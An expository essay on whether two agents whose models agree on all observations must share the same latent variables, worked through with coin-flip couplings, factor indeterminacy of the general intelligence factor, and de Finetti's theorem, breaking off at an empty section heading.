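# Whether learned concepts depend on unobserved choices of underlying probability space

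## The question, and the probability theory it needs

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that is not directly observed but that a model includes to explain observations. Psychologists posit general intelligence to explain test scores, and a statistician may posit a bias to explain a coin's flips. Two people can agree on the probability of every observation and still posit different latents, in which case it is unclear whether one person's latent corresponds to anything in the other's model.

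*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) sets up the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob. Each has learned a model of the same environment, and the two models make the same predictions about some set of observables but may contain different latents. The problem is to determine when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's. To understand the concepts of another mind, such as that of a person from another culture or an AI system, we need a way to translate them into our own. If shared predictions do not settle how the two sets of concepts are related, a translation that fits every observation may still be wrong.

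Philosophers knew the worry long before anyone put it in terms of probability. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, considered the thesis that a scientific theory always has a rival that fits all the same evidence but contradicts it. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book contradicts the old one, but Quine thought the man in the street would be right to call the difference terminological. He therefore settled on a stricter version, which Johannesson (2022) quotes in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, that our system of the world has empirically equivalent alternatives that no "reconstrual of predicates however devious" can reconcile with it. Quine left open whether this is true. Johannesson proves it for all consistent theories that have a mechanically listable set of axioms and posit infinitely many theoretical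 entities.

The electron example applies directly to latents. If Bob's latent is just Alice's with the labels exchanged, they have no real disagreement. But latents add a complication with no obvious counterpart in Quine's logical setting, where the full statements of two theories determine whether any translation between them works. Two fully specified probabilistic models can leave that question open, because neither includes the other agent's latent, so neither gives a joint distribution over the two latents.

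### Two models of one coin

Suppose somebody flips a coin twice. The observables are the two results, X1 and X2, and X is the pair. Alice and Bob agree that two heads (HH) and two tails (TT) each have probability 5/16, and that HT and TH each have probability 3/16. The flips therefore match with probability 5/8, compared with 1/2 for a fair coin.

A probability space is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each event, where an event is a set of outcomes. A space with four outcomes is enough to describe the flips alone. A random variable is a function on the outcomes. For example, X1 maps both HH and HT to "heads".

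Alice explains the surplus of matching flips by supposing that the coin leans to heads or tails with equal probability, and that each flip lands the way the coin leans with probability 3/4. In Bob's model, the first flip is fair, and the second "sticks" (repeats the first) with probability 1/4 and is otherwise a fresh fair flip. Each is a generative model, a joint distribution over latents and observables that describes how the latents produce the observables. Both give the agreed odds. For example, the probability of two heads is ½(9/16 + 1/16) = 5/16 in Alice's model and ½(1/4 + 3/4 · 1/2) = 5/16 in Bob's.

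Bayes' rule turns each model round, from "how likely are these flips, given the latent?" to "how likely is the latent, given these flips?"

| Flips | Probability | Chance that the coin leans to heads (Alice) | Chance that the second flip stuck (Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 5/16 | 9/10 | 2/5 |
| HT | 3/16 | 1/2 | 0 |
| TH | 3/16 | 1/2 | 0 |
| TT | 5/16 | 1/10 | 2/5 |

The last two columns give P(Λ | X), the conditional distribution of each agent's latent Λ (capital lambda) given the observables X. Since Alice and Bob share P(X), multiplying it by P(Λ | X) recovers the joint distribution in each agent's generative model. So we can treat a latent as a conditional distribution given the observables, whatever causal structure the agent assumes.

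The entropy H(Λ) measures uncertainty about Λ as the average number of bits needed to specify it. Alice's lean, an even choice between two values, has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(A | B) is the average number of bits that someone who knows B still needs to specify A, and it is zero exactly when A is a function of B. After two matching flips, Alice is 90% sure of the lean and needs another 0.47 bits, while after two different flips she still needs the full bit. H(Λ | X), the average over both cases, is about 0.67 bits for Alice's lean, and the same calculation gives about 0.61 bits for Bob's sticking. Both values are above zero, so neither agent can determine the latent with certainty from the flips.

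A latent is determined if it is a function of the observables with probability one. "The two flips match" and "the first flip" are determined latents, but the lean and the sticking are not. The definition allows even something as visible as the first flip to be a latent, which may seem odd, but such cases turn out to matter.

### Mediators and redundant latents

A mediator is a latent that accounts for the dependence between the parts of the observables, meaning that the parts are independent given the latent. Alice's lean is a mediator because, given the lean, the first flip provides no further information about the second. Bob's sticking is not a mediator, because if the second flip stuck, the first flip determines its result.

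A mediator can also be trivial. Wentworth and Lorell point out that X1 mediates between X1 and X2, because once X1 is known, it cannot depend on anything else. "The first flip" is therefore both a mediator and a determined latent, while Alice's lean is a mediator but not determined.

A redundant latent is one that an observer can determine from each part of the observables alone. It must equal both f1(X1) and f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2, so H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2) are both zero. Alice and Bob's coin has no interesting redundant latents. All four results of the two flips are possible, so f1(heads) and f1(tails) must each equal both f2(heads) and f2(tails), which means the latent can take only one value. If the coin is instead a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, the face on the coin is redundant, because either flip reveals it. The face is also a mediator. Wentworth and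 Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

Exact redundancy is rare, but approximate redundancy is more common. Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, flipped in two batches of a thousand. The second batch nearly determines the median flip of the first (heads or tails, whichever came up more), leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias very close to one half, because their two batches can easily have different medians.

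A redundant latent is always determined, because a function of one part of X is also a function of X. Both definitions depend on how the agents divide X into parts, and Wentworth and Lorell have to assume that Alice and Bob can agree on a division. Whether a latent is determined does not depend on the division.

### Larger probability spaces

The four-outcome space cannot represent a lean. Alice needs eight outcomes, one for each combination of a lean and a result of the flips, and she can recover the original four by ignoring the lean. This larger space is called an extension because it maps onto the original and preserves all its probabilities. Tao (2012), in *Topics in Random Matrix Theory*, remarks that people could in principle list every random variable they will ever want and build the sample space to match, but that in practice they add new sources of randomness as needed and extend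 the space each time.

That habit is safe only under a rule that Tao calls a dogma. Probability theory may study only the concepts, and perform only the operations, that survive extension of the sample space. He compares it to the rule that geometers study only what does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The number of outcomes in an event does not survive, since "both heads" contains one outcome in the original space and two in Alice's. Its probability is 5/16 in both, so probability does survive, as do independence and entropy. Random variables also survive, because a function on the original space defines a function on the extended one that ignores the added detail.

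The dogma covers only a space and its successive extensions, so it does not remove the worry about hidden choices of probability space. Alice and Bob extended the same space in different ways, and Bob's space is not an extension of Alice's. Her eight-outcome space has no event "the coin leans to heads and the second flip stuck", so it assigns that event no probability for a further extension to preserve.

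### Putting both latents into one distribution

Comparing the latents requires a probability space that extends both Alice's and Bob's. *Probability Space Extensions and Relative Products* builds one in two steps. It first takes all pairs of one outcome from Alice's space and one from Bob's, and keeps only those in which the flips are the same. Each remaining pair is an outcome of the combined space, and specifies a lean, whether the second flip sticks or is fresh, and one result of the flips. The second step assigns probabilities to these outcomes so that ignoring whether the second flip sticks gives back Alice's model, and ignoring the lean gives back Bob's.

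Any such assignment is a coupling over the observables: a joint distribution of both agents' latents and X that agrees with each agent's own model. (Probabilists also speak of gluing the two models together, or of an amalgamation.) One coupling is always easy to write down. Draw X, then draw each latent from its own conditional distribution without regard to the other:

Q(a, b, x) = P(x) · P(a | x) · P(b | x)

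Summing over Bob's values b leaves P(x) · P(a | x), which is Alice's model, and summing over a leaves Bob's. This combined distribution is the conditionally independent coupling. *Compositories and Gleaves* (2013) writes the finite formula equivalently as the product of the two joint distributions divided by the distribution of what they share. It also notes that this is the only way to combine them that makes the two sides independent given the shared part.

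The construction needs some care for infinite spaces. Gupta (2013), in *The Topology of Information on the Space of Probability Measures*, states that a coupling exists whenever all the variables take values in Polish spaces, which are complete metric spaces with a countable dense subset. A Polish space with its events is a standard Borel space. *Probability Space Extensions and Relative Products* explains that every standard Borel space is either countable or has the same structure of events as the real line, and that a countable list of real-valued measurements also takes values in a standard Borel space. *Convergence of Markov chain transition probabilities* (2020) records the same gluing lemma for Borel spaces as a routine tool.

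Outside such spaces, a coupling can fail to exist. The essay's counterexample starts from a random number X between 0 and 1 and a set A that has no length, because every measurable set inside A has length zero and every measurable set containing A has length one. One extension has a variable that always lies in A and equals X almost surely. Another has a variable that never lies in A and also equals X almost surely. No single space can extend both. The counterexample does not apply to Alice and Bob, because a latent in the sense used here is a proper conditional distribution given the original space, and the essay proves that the conditionally independent coupling exists as long as one of the two extensions comes from such a distribution.

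So a coupling exists, and usually there are many. After two heads, Alice assigns a probability of 0.9 to the coin leaning to heads, and Bob assigns a probability of 0.4 to the second flip having stuck. The conditionally independent coupling gives both together a probability of 0.36, but any value from 0.3 to 0.4 is compatible with the two models. After two tails, the range is 0 to 0.1. After mixed flips, only one coupling is possible, because Bob is certain that the second flip did not stick. The probability that the coin leans to heads, given that the second flip stuck, can therefore be anything from 3/8 to 5/8, depending on the coupling. Flipping more pairs of coins would not narrow this range if only the flips are recorded, because all these couplings give the flips the same distribution.

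All of this assumes that Alice and Bob are talking about the same draw of X, meaning the same two flips and not just flips with the same odds. An example from Tao shows how strong this assumption is. Let X and Y each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The probability that they are equal is 1/2 if they are independent, 1 if Y is a copy of X, and 0 if Y is −X, so their separate distributions don't determine it. Similarly, if Alice watches a coin in one room and Bob watches another coin with the same statistics next door, then P(X) = P(Y), but this doesn't determine how Alice's first flip relates to Bob's, let alone how their latents do. Wentworth and Lorell's condition of agreement equates only the two distributions, but their theorems concern latents and observables that already have a joint distribution, so the theorems also assume a common draw. This assumption is harmless when two people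 watch one coin, but less obviously so for two minds that have learned from different samples of the world.

### When the observables leave nothing to choose

The range from 3/8 to 5/8 raises the question of when a coupling is unique. The answer is a rule on which every later case relies:

*The observables fix a latent's joint distribution with every possible partner exactly when the latent is determined.*

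To prove one direction of the rule, suppose that X determines Alice's latent, so Λ = f(X). Every coupling must agree with her model, so Λ equals f(X) with probability one in every coupling. The joint distribution of Λ, Bob's latent and X is therefore that of f(X), Bob's latent and X, which Bob's model already specifies. There is thus only one coupling. Gupta's lemma includes this direction: the coupling is unique if either latent is a function of the shared variable.

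For the other direction, suppose that Λ is not determined by X, and give Bob a latent Λ′ with the same conditional distribution given X, so that his model duplicates Alice's. At least two couplings agree with both models. In one, Λ′ always equals Λ. In the other, Λ and Λ′ are independent given X, and they must sometimes differ. Suppose they never did. Let E be any event about Λ, with probability p given X, and let E′ be the matching event about Λ′. E and E′ would always happen together, so the probability of both given X would be p. By independence it would also be p², so p would be 0 or 1. Since this would hold for every event E, X would leave no uncertainty about Λ, and Λ would be a function of X, which contradicts the assumption. The two couplings are therefore different distributions, and the observables do not determine which one holds.

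The difference is large in the coin example. Suppose Bob drops sticking and adopts Alice's exact model, so that both now use a lean to heads or tails. Under the first coupling, their leans always agree. Under the conditionally independent coupling, they agree 82% of the time after matching flips and 50% after mixed ones, or 70% overall. Under a third coupling, they agree only 50% of the time overall. So even when two agents have identical models and identical data, X does not determine whether "the lean" is one variable or two.

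Wentworth and Lorell calculate how large this freedom is. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far one distribution is from another, to compare the coupling in which a latent equals its copy with the one in which the two are conditionally independent. The divergence is exactly H(Λ | X), which is 0.67 bits for the lean. An inequality they use elsewhere in the same paper shows that no coupling of Λ with any variable is further than H(Λ | X) from the conditionally independent one. A latent that is nearly determined by X therefore has a nearly fixed relation to every partner, so the rule can be used on real data, where exact functions are hard to find. The limit can be much larger than the true maximum. For Alice's lean and Bob's sticking it is about 0.61 bits (the smaller of their two conditional entropies), while all the couplings that exist are within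 0.09 bits.

The word "every" in the rule matters because a particular pair of latents can have a fixed relation even though neither is determined. In *Analysis on spaces of measures*, Bertucci (2026) states that gluing two distributions along X amounts to choosing, for almost every value x, a coupling of the two conditional distributions at x. Only one coupling exists if either latent is certain at x, and more than one exists if both are uncertain. So the relation is fixed when, at almost every x, at least one of the two latents is certain. Suppose Alice names a winner: heads after two heads, tails after two tails, and the result of a separate tie-breaking toss after mixed flips. Her winner is uncertain only when the flips differ, and Bob's sticking is uncertain only when they match, so the two have only one coupling even though neither is a function of X. If Alice does not know which latent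 Bob uses, only a determined latent guarantees her a fixed relation to his.

If the coin really has a lean, Alice and Bob may both mean that lean, since they live in one world with one coin. But then something besides the agreed distribution of X ties their latents together. It could be a fact that someone could observe, such as where the weight sits in the metal or how the next thousand flips go. That fact belongs in a longer list of observables, which may well determine the lean, or nearly determine it. If the tie instead makes no difference to any observation, agreement in prediction cannot establish it. The rule always applies relative to a choice of X, and enlarging X can determine latents that are already there, whereas extending the sample space only makes room for more.

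### Whether the relation is fixed, and whether the latents match

We can use the rule to determine whether the observables fix the relation between Alice's latent and Bob's. If they do, we still need to determine whether the latents match, meaning that each is a function of the other.

When the data determine two latents, the relation between them is fixed, but they can still be independent. Let Alice's latent be the first flip and Bob's be whether the flips match. The first flip is heads with probability 1/2, the flips match with probability 5/8, and both happen together with probability 5/16. This is the product of the two probabilities, so the latents are independent, and knowing one gives no information about the other. This is true even though Alice and Bob predict the same flips, each can compute both latents from the data, and no choice of coupling remains. If Alice's latent were instead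 "the number of heads is even", it would match Bob's perfectly, as a relabelling of the kind Quine set aside. In an intermediate case, Alice tracks the first flip and Bob tracks the whole pair, so her latent is a function of his but not the reverse.

When the observables do not fix the relation, they can sometimes still rule out a match. Alice's lean has an entropy of 1 bit and Bob's sticking has 0.81. Variables that are functions of each other have equal entropy, so these two do not match under any coupling. But the observables can never guarantee a match for an undetermined latent. Suppose Alice's latent were a function of Bob's in every coupling, including the one where the two are independent given X. Her latent would then be independent of itself given X, and by the p = p² argument it would be a function of X.

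A guarantee of translation based only on shared predictions therefore covers only latents that the observables determine, exactly or nearly. This restriction matters because people usually posit a latent when they think the world contains more than they have observed. For example, Alice's lean was supposed to be a fact about the coin, but two flips do not determine it.

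## The general intelligence factor in test scores

Psychologists have argued about an undetermined latent variable since the 1920s. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman explained this by a general ability he called g. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) proposed that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function". In a passage that *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* reproduces, he wrote that what remained of each activity seemed wholly different from what remained of the others.

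The one-factor model puts this into an equation. If every test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a person's score on test i is

Xᵢ = λᵢF + Uᵢ

Here F is the common factor, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly test i depends on F, and Uᵢ is the part unique to that test, a mixture of special skill and luck. The unique parts are independent of F and of one another. For simplicity, we assume that all the variables are normally distributed. F is a mediator because the scores are independent of one another once F is known.

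The model implies that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so Spearman could check it without observing F. With three tests, the correlations give the loadings (λ1² is r12 · r13 / r23, where r12 is the correlation between tests 1 and 2). With four, the model also implies equations that the data can violate, such as r12 · r34 = r13 · r24. Steiger remarks in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* (1994) that the early factor analysts found this almost magical. The loadings are identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the scores determines them, except that all their signs can be reversed at once.

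Not everyone accepted that a general factor explained the correlations. Godfrey Thomson, whose long quarrel with Spearman is the subject of *A Gaggle of g's*, called the factor a mathematical rather than a psychological phenomenon. But even if everyone accepted the model and agreed on every loading, the scores would not determine F. The American statistician E. B. Wilson raised this problem in 1928, in a review of Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man*.

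Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, traces the simplest form of the argument to Wilson. Three tests give three scores per person, but the model has four unknowns per person: F and three unique parts. In general, p scores have to determine p + 1 unknowns. Testing more people does not help, since each new person brings another F. Steiger stresses that this is not a sampling problem, since it remains even when we know the population correlations exactly.

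### Guttman's bound

Counting unknowns shows that F is not determined, but not how much freedom is left. Louis Guttman worked that out in 1955. Write

F = F̂ + E

where F̂ is the best prediction of F from the scores (a weighted sum of them) and E is the residual, which is independent of the scores. Let ρ² be the share of F's variance that the tests predict. Then F̂ has variance ρ² and E has variance 1 − ρ².

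Now reverse the sign of the residual, which gives F′ = F̂ − E. This new variable also has variance 1. Its covariance with each test is still λᵢ, because E had no covariance with any test to begin with. If we define new unique parts U′ᵢ = Xᵢ − λᵢF′, the covariance of any two of them is

λᵢλⱼ − λᵢλⱼ − λᵢλⱼ + λᵢλⱼ = 0

and the covariance of each with F′ is λᵢ − λᵢ = 0. So F′ satisfies every requirement of the model, with the same loadings as F. But the correlation between the two factors is only

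ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

No valid pair of factors can have a lower correlation than the pair produced by the sign reversal. Suppose Alice's factor is F̂ + E and Bob's is F̂ + E′. They share F̂, since it depends only on the loadings and the scores, so their factors correlate at ρ² plus the covariance of E and E′. E and E′ each have variance 1 − ρ², so their covariance cannot be below −(1 − ρ²), which is the value that the sign reversal gives.

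In the terms of the previous section, Alice and Bob have identical models, and each choice of how E relates to E′ is a coupling over the observables. At one extreme, the residuals are opposite and the factors correlate at 2ρ² − 1. In the conditionally independent coupling, the residuals are unrelated and the factors correlate at ρ². At the other extreme, the residuals are equal and the factors are the same variable. The scores are the same in every case, as we would expect from the rule about determined latents.

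For some numbers, let every loading be 0.5, so that any two tests correlate at 0.25. F̂ is then proportional to the total score. The total of p tests has covariance 0.5p with F and variance p + 0.25p(p − 1), so

ρ² = 0.25p / (1 + 0.25(p − 1))

| Tests | Lowest correlation, 2ρ² − 1 | Correlation under conditional independence, ρ² | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
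| 27 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 297 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

With three tests, Alice and Bob can each have a valid general factor and the two factors can be uncorrelated, which makes them independent because all the variables are jointly normal. For a student with exactly average scores on all three tests, F̂ is 0 and a residual of typical size is about 0.7, so Alice may place the student 0.7 above average in general intelligence while Bob places the same student 0.7 below. Across all students, they then agree on who is above average only half the time. Even with 27 tests, they disagree about roughly one student in five in the worst case.

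*How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) sets a minimum of 50% for the variance that estimated scores should share with their factor, and calls 80% or 90% more reasonable. If every test has a loading of 0.5, reaching 50%, 80% and 90% takes 3, 12 and 27 tests respectively. At the 50% minimum, two factors that fit the same test scores equally well can be uncorrelated.

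Psychologists usually name a factor after the tests that load on it most. F and F′ have the same loadings on every test, so the loadings cannot determine which is the right factor. Peeters concludes that the model's parameters cannot strictly fix what a factor means.

### Replacing the factor with its prediction

Alice and Bob could avoid the problem by agreeing to use F̂. It is a function of the scores, so it is a determined latent and they cannot differ about it. But it is not a factor in the sense of the model, partly because its variance is ρ² and the model requires 1.

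More seriously, F̂ is not a mediator. In the three-test example, it is the average of the three scores. Among people with the same average, anyone who did better on the first test must have done worse on the other two combined, so the scores correlate at −0.5 given F̂. With p tests, the correlation is −1/(p − 1), or about −0.04 for 27 tests. The average therefore nearly explains the correlations in a long battery, but in a short one Alice and Bob have to choose between a latent that explains the correlations and one that the data determine.

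Steiger discusses component analysis, a family of methods that take the second option and keep every latent a function of the tests. One drawback is that the leftover parts of the tests stay correlated. Another objection, which *Extending the debate between Spearman and Wilson 1929* (Beauducel and Hilger, 2014) touches on, is that people generally take a factor to be something that affects several tests. A weighted sum of scores is an effect of whatever produced the scores, so it cannot be their cause.

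Steiger and Peeters both build the alternative factors by adding to F̂ a scaled random variable s that is unrelated to the tests. Peeters defines these factors on the same probability space as the scores, which works only if that space already has some randomness besides the scores. Otherwise Alice and Bob must each extend the space, as they did for the coin, before either can have a factor.

Steiger's version requires only that s be *uncorrelated* with the tests, which is weaker than independence and allows some odd candidates. For example, when the scores are jointly normal, (X1² − 1)/√2 has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with any test. Adding a suitable multiple of it to F̂ gives a "factor" that is a function of the scores and still reproduces every loading and correlation. This factor is not a mediator, because subtracting each score's linear regression on it leaves residuals that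 are uncorrelated but not independent. A model that restricts only correlations therefore allows even more factors than Guttman's argument needs.

### Extending the battery

In 1929, Spearman proposed a remedy, which was to add one test that has no unique part and so measures g perfectly. Beauducel and Hilger quote Wilson's reply that in that case "we may throw away all our scaffolding" and identify the factor with the test. Wilson was right, because the remedy turns F into a determined latent by adding F itself to the observables, so the other tests are no longer needed to define it.

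A more promising reply is to add tests, none of which has to be perfect. The English mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio showed in the early 1930s that the undetermined part of g vanishes as the number of tests goes to infinity. With loadings of 0.5, ρ² and the minimum correlation both approach 1, much as a long run of flips can determine a coin's bias. Peeters generalizes this to models with several factors. All the valid factors converge on F̂ if the number of tests grows without limit, each factor keeps a fixed share of them, and the nonzero loadings (weighted by the precision of the tests) do not shrink toward zero. If every test has a unique part, no finite battery removes the indeterminacy completely.

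In *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy* (1978), Mulaik and McDonald showed that adding an infinite sequence of tests determines the factor of that sequence, but not which factor the original tests had. Adding a different sequence can fit the original tests equally well and determine a different factor.

In the three-test example, let F and F′ be Alice's and Bob's uncorrelated factors. Alice adds tests that each consist of 0.5F plus fresh noise, and Bob does the same with F′. In each extended battery, every pair of tests correlates at 0.25, including pairs with one old test and one new one. Both batteries contain the original three tests and fit a one-factor model perfectly, however many tests are added. In the limit, Alice's battery determines F and Bob's determines F′, so each can report that the indeterminacy has gone away, even though F and F′ are still independent.

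The disagreement would appear if somebody gave both batteries to the same people. Alice's new tests would not correlate with Bob's at all, so the combined battery would not fit one factor. This evidence comes from the new tests and could not have come from the original three. The disagreement is harder to detect when the starting battery is long. If Alice and Bob begin with 27 tests, their factors correlate at 0.8 or more, and their new tests must correlate at 0.2 or more, compared with 0.25 under a single factor.

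Peeters's theorem and Mulaik and McDonald's result are compatible. By the theorem, if all the tests in a sequence follow one model, the sequence has one factor. But a psychologist with a dozen tests cannot use the theorem to determine which sequence those tests belong to.

Steiger, who had argued with defenders of the model since the 1970s, harshly criticizes appeals to an infinite domain of tests. He writes that their proponents never explain how to define the domain without circularity, since a test belongs to it only if it measures the factor that the domain is supposed to determine. He is equally critical of Mulaik's later proposal to add new tests in a series of studies and see whether the earlier factor holds up. If it does, Steiger answers, the latest battery determines the factor exactly as far as its own ρ² allows. If it does not, the researcher can always blame the choice of tests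 or the sample of people.

This seems too harsh on the series of studies. Going from 3 tests to 27 raises the minimum correlation from 0 to 0.8, which is a large gain for anyone who wants to know whether two psychologists mean the same thing. Steiger's point is a valid objection to claiming that gain before anyone has written the tests.

### One uncertain factor or many

Peter Schönemann revived Wilson's objection in the early 1970s, after a decade of little discussion, and later pressed it with Steiger. In the 1980s the statistician David Bartholomew offered an apparently simple reply. He argued that F is a random variable, so the scores leave some uncertainty about it, and the right response is to report that uncertainty. For the student with three average scores, F lies between about −1.4 and 1.4 with 95% probability. On this view there is one factor, and the model gives a valid conditional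 distribution for it.

Michael Maraun rejected this in 1996, in the lead article of a journal issue devoted to the dispute. He held that a variable is a common factor if and only if it satisfies the model's equations. Infinitely many variables do, and talk of *the* factor behind the tests assumes something that the equations do not contain. One reply was that his argument would also condemn item response theory, the family of models behind many standardized exams, along with most other psychological measurement. That would be unwelcome, but it does not show that Maraun was mistaken. The same reply also relied on a domain of possible behavior from which the tests are drawn, but this domain again needs a definition that does not mention the factor.

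Bartholomew's answer is enough for Alice to state her uncertainty about every student and make all the predictions that the model allows, but not to compare her factor with Bob's. They would report the same interval for each student whether their factors were identical or, with three tests, independent. Bartholomew's view gives them a common factor only if we also assume that there is a single g in the world and that both of them are referring to it. As with the coin's lean, they cannot establish this from the scores they agree on.

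Peeters instead objects that reporting the uncertainty does not make F̂ behave like the factor the model postulates. That is true, but Bartholomew's argument does not require F̂ to be the factor.

The mathematics is no longer in dispute, but the problem is mostly neglected. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, observes that few textbooks on multivariate statistics mention it, so many researchers do not know that infinitely many sets of factor scores fit any given model equally well. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) argues that indeterminacy threatens the validity of psychological measurement because it blurs the link between a factor and the concept it is meant to capture.

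Peeters is more hopeful. The model may be poorly suited to a traditional survey with a few dozen questions, but it suits data with thousands of measured features, where the valid factors nearly coincide. Peeters also treats the model as the simplest generative neural network, with one layer of latents above the data. In a network with many such layers, each layer usually has fewer variables below it to determine it than the previous layer had. From a thought experiment with stacked factor models, Peeters expects that the data will eventually carry no information about some higher layer. For a latent in that layer, ρ² is 0 and Guttman's minimum is −1, so Alice's latent and Bob's could be exact opposites.

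## The bias of a coin and the positions of nodes in a network

Adding tests did not reveal which general factor the original tests had, because two psychologists could add different tests. Further flips of one coin involve no such choice, because the flips are interchangeable. Formally, a sequence of flips is exchangeable if the probability of any string of results depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, so that HHT, HTH and THH are equally likely. Exchangeable flips need not be independent. Someone who does not know a coin's bias will expect more heads after a run of heads, but the order of the earlier flips will not change that expectation.

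Around 1930, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an unknown bias can explain every infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails. The theorem has two parts, as Diaconis and Janson (2007), in *Graph limits and exchangeable random graphs*, state it. With probability one, the share of heads in the first n flips approaches a limit B as n grows. And if μ is the distribution of B, a particular string of n flips with s heads has probability

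∫ bˢ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ˢ μ(db)

This is the probability that independent flips with bias b would produce the string, averaged over the possible values of b. The flips are therefore independent given B, which makes B a mediator. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) compares the process to drawing a coin's weight from a distribution and then flipping that coin repeatedly.

The bias B is a function of the flips, although it is usually introduced as a hidden property of the coin. It is therefore a determined latent, so if Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of one infinite sequence, they have the same B in every coupling. They also agree on μ, which *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures* (2015) notes is unique. B is also redundant, because either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered flips alone determine it.

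Alice and Bob can still disagree about what explains B. Suppose Alice posits a latent M, the position of the weight in the metal, and assumes that the flips are independent given M, each with probability p(M) of heads. By the law of large numbers, the share of heads approaches p(M), so p(M) = B. Bob may posit a different latent, such as the shape of the coin's edge, but his probability of heads must also equal B. If two positions of the weight give the same probability of heads, no number of flips can distinguish them, so the flips can determine B without determining M.

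### What a finite number of flips leaves open

Any observer sees only finitely many flips. Suppose Alice thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, while Bob thinks there are only two kinds of coin, equally common, with biases of about 0.211 and 0.789 (exactly 1/2 ± 1/√12). If B is the bias, the probability of any string of n flips is the average of a polynomial of degree n in B, so it depends only on the averages of B, B² and so on up to Bⁿ. The average of Bᵏ is also the probability that k flips in a row all land heads.

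| Run | Alice: uniform bias | Bob: 0.211 or 0.789 |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two heads | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Three heads | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Four heads | 1/5 | 7/36 |

Alice and Bob agree on every string of up to three flips and first differ at four, where the gap is 1/180.

If the observables are three flips, the two biases cannot match under any coupling. Alice's cannot be a function of Bob's, because a variable with two values cannot determine one with a continuum of values. Bob's cannot be a function of Alice's either. If it were, Bob's bias would be 0.789 exactly when Alice's fell in some set A. To fit both models, the values in A would need an average of 0.789 and an average square of 0.789², so they could have no spread. But A would need probability one half under Alice's uniform distribution, where any single value has probability zero.

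Longer strings reduce the problem but do not remove it. For any n, there are n biases that, with suitable weights, reproduce Alice's probabilities for every string of up to 2n − 1 flips. If Bob uses 500 such biases, he agrees with Alice on all strings of up to 999 flips, though his bias still takes only 500 values. The difference hardly matters in practice at that length, because 999 flips determine either agent's bias to within a few hundredths.

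Flipping one coin many times also reveals only that coin's B, not μ. If heads make up half of a very long sequence, Bob must be wrong about this coin, but testing Alice's belief that all biases are equally common would require flipping many coins. Orbanz and Roy (2013) point out in *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* that de Finetti's theorem does not help in choosing μ.

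They warn that an agent who keeps updating on the flips will in general become certain of some bias, but it may be the wrong one if the data came from someone else's prior. Suppose that a coin lands heads 60% of the time in the long run. Each head multiplies Bob's odds on 0.789 over 0.211 by about 3.7 and each tail divides them by the same number, so the surplus of heads makes him ever more certain of 0.789. The theorem still holds, because B equals the limiting share of heads with probability one under Bob's distribution, which gives such a sequence probability zero. The guarantee of a shared bias therefore covers agents who accept the same distribution for the sequence, but not everyone who watches the same coin.

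### An exchangeable pair with no bias

A hat holds two tickets, one marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and someone draws both. The results HT and TH each have probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable, meaning that swapping the draws does not change the probabilities. *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* (Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan, 2014) shows that no bias can explain this pair. If the draws were independent given a bias B, the probability of heads, then the probability of two heads would be the average of B². That probability is 0, so B would have to be 0. But the probability of two tails is also 0, so by the same argument B would have to be 1.

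The two draws have mediators, including the first result, but no latent makes them independent *with the same probability of heads*. Uncertainty about a common bias can only produce a correlation of zero or more, and these draws are negatively correlated.

A formula like de Finetti's still holds if we allow negative "probabilities". Janson and colleagues reproduce the hat by giving weight 2 to a fair coin and −1/2 each to a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin. The chance of two heads is then 2 · 1/4 − 1/2 = 0, as required. Weights of 9/8 each on biases of 1/3 and 2/3, with −5/8 each on the two-headed and two-tailed coins, also work. So Alice and Bob could not agree on a prior for the hat even if they both accepted negative weights.

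*Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* (2016) gives a test for whether a finite exchangeable string of heads and tails has a genuine prior, with no negative weights. The test requires two easily computed matrices to be positive semi-definite. For two draws, this means that two heads must be at least as likely as they would be if the draws were independent. Independence would give two heads a probability of 1/4 in both of our examples, so the hat fails with a probability of 0, and the coin from the start of the report passes with 5/16. Alice's lean was in effect a prior with half its weight on each of the biases 1/4 and 3/4.

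The hat fails because no third draw could be exchangeable with the other two. *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability* (Diaconis, 1977) shows that if a short exchangeable sequence extends to one of length n, a mixture of independent flips describes the short sequence with an error that shrinks like 1/n. For k draws out of n with two possible results, *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) bounds the error by 4k/n in variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. For two tickets from a hat of a thousand, the bound is 0.008. An agent who posits a bias therefore assumes that the flips belong to a much longer exchangeable sequence, which the agent cannot confirm from the flips alone.

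### Hidden labels in a network

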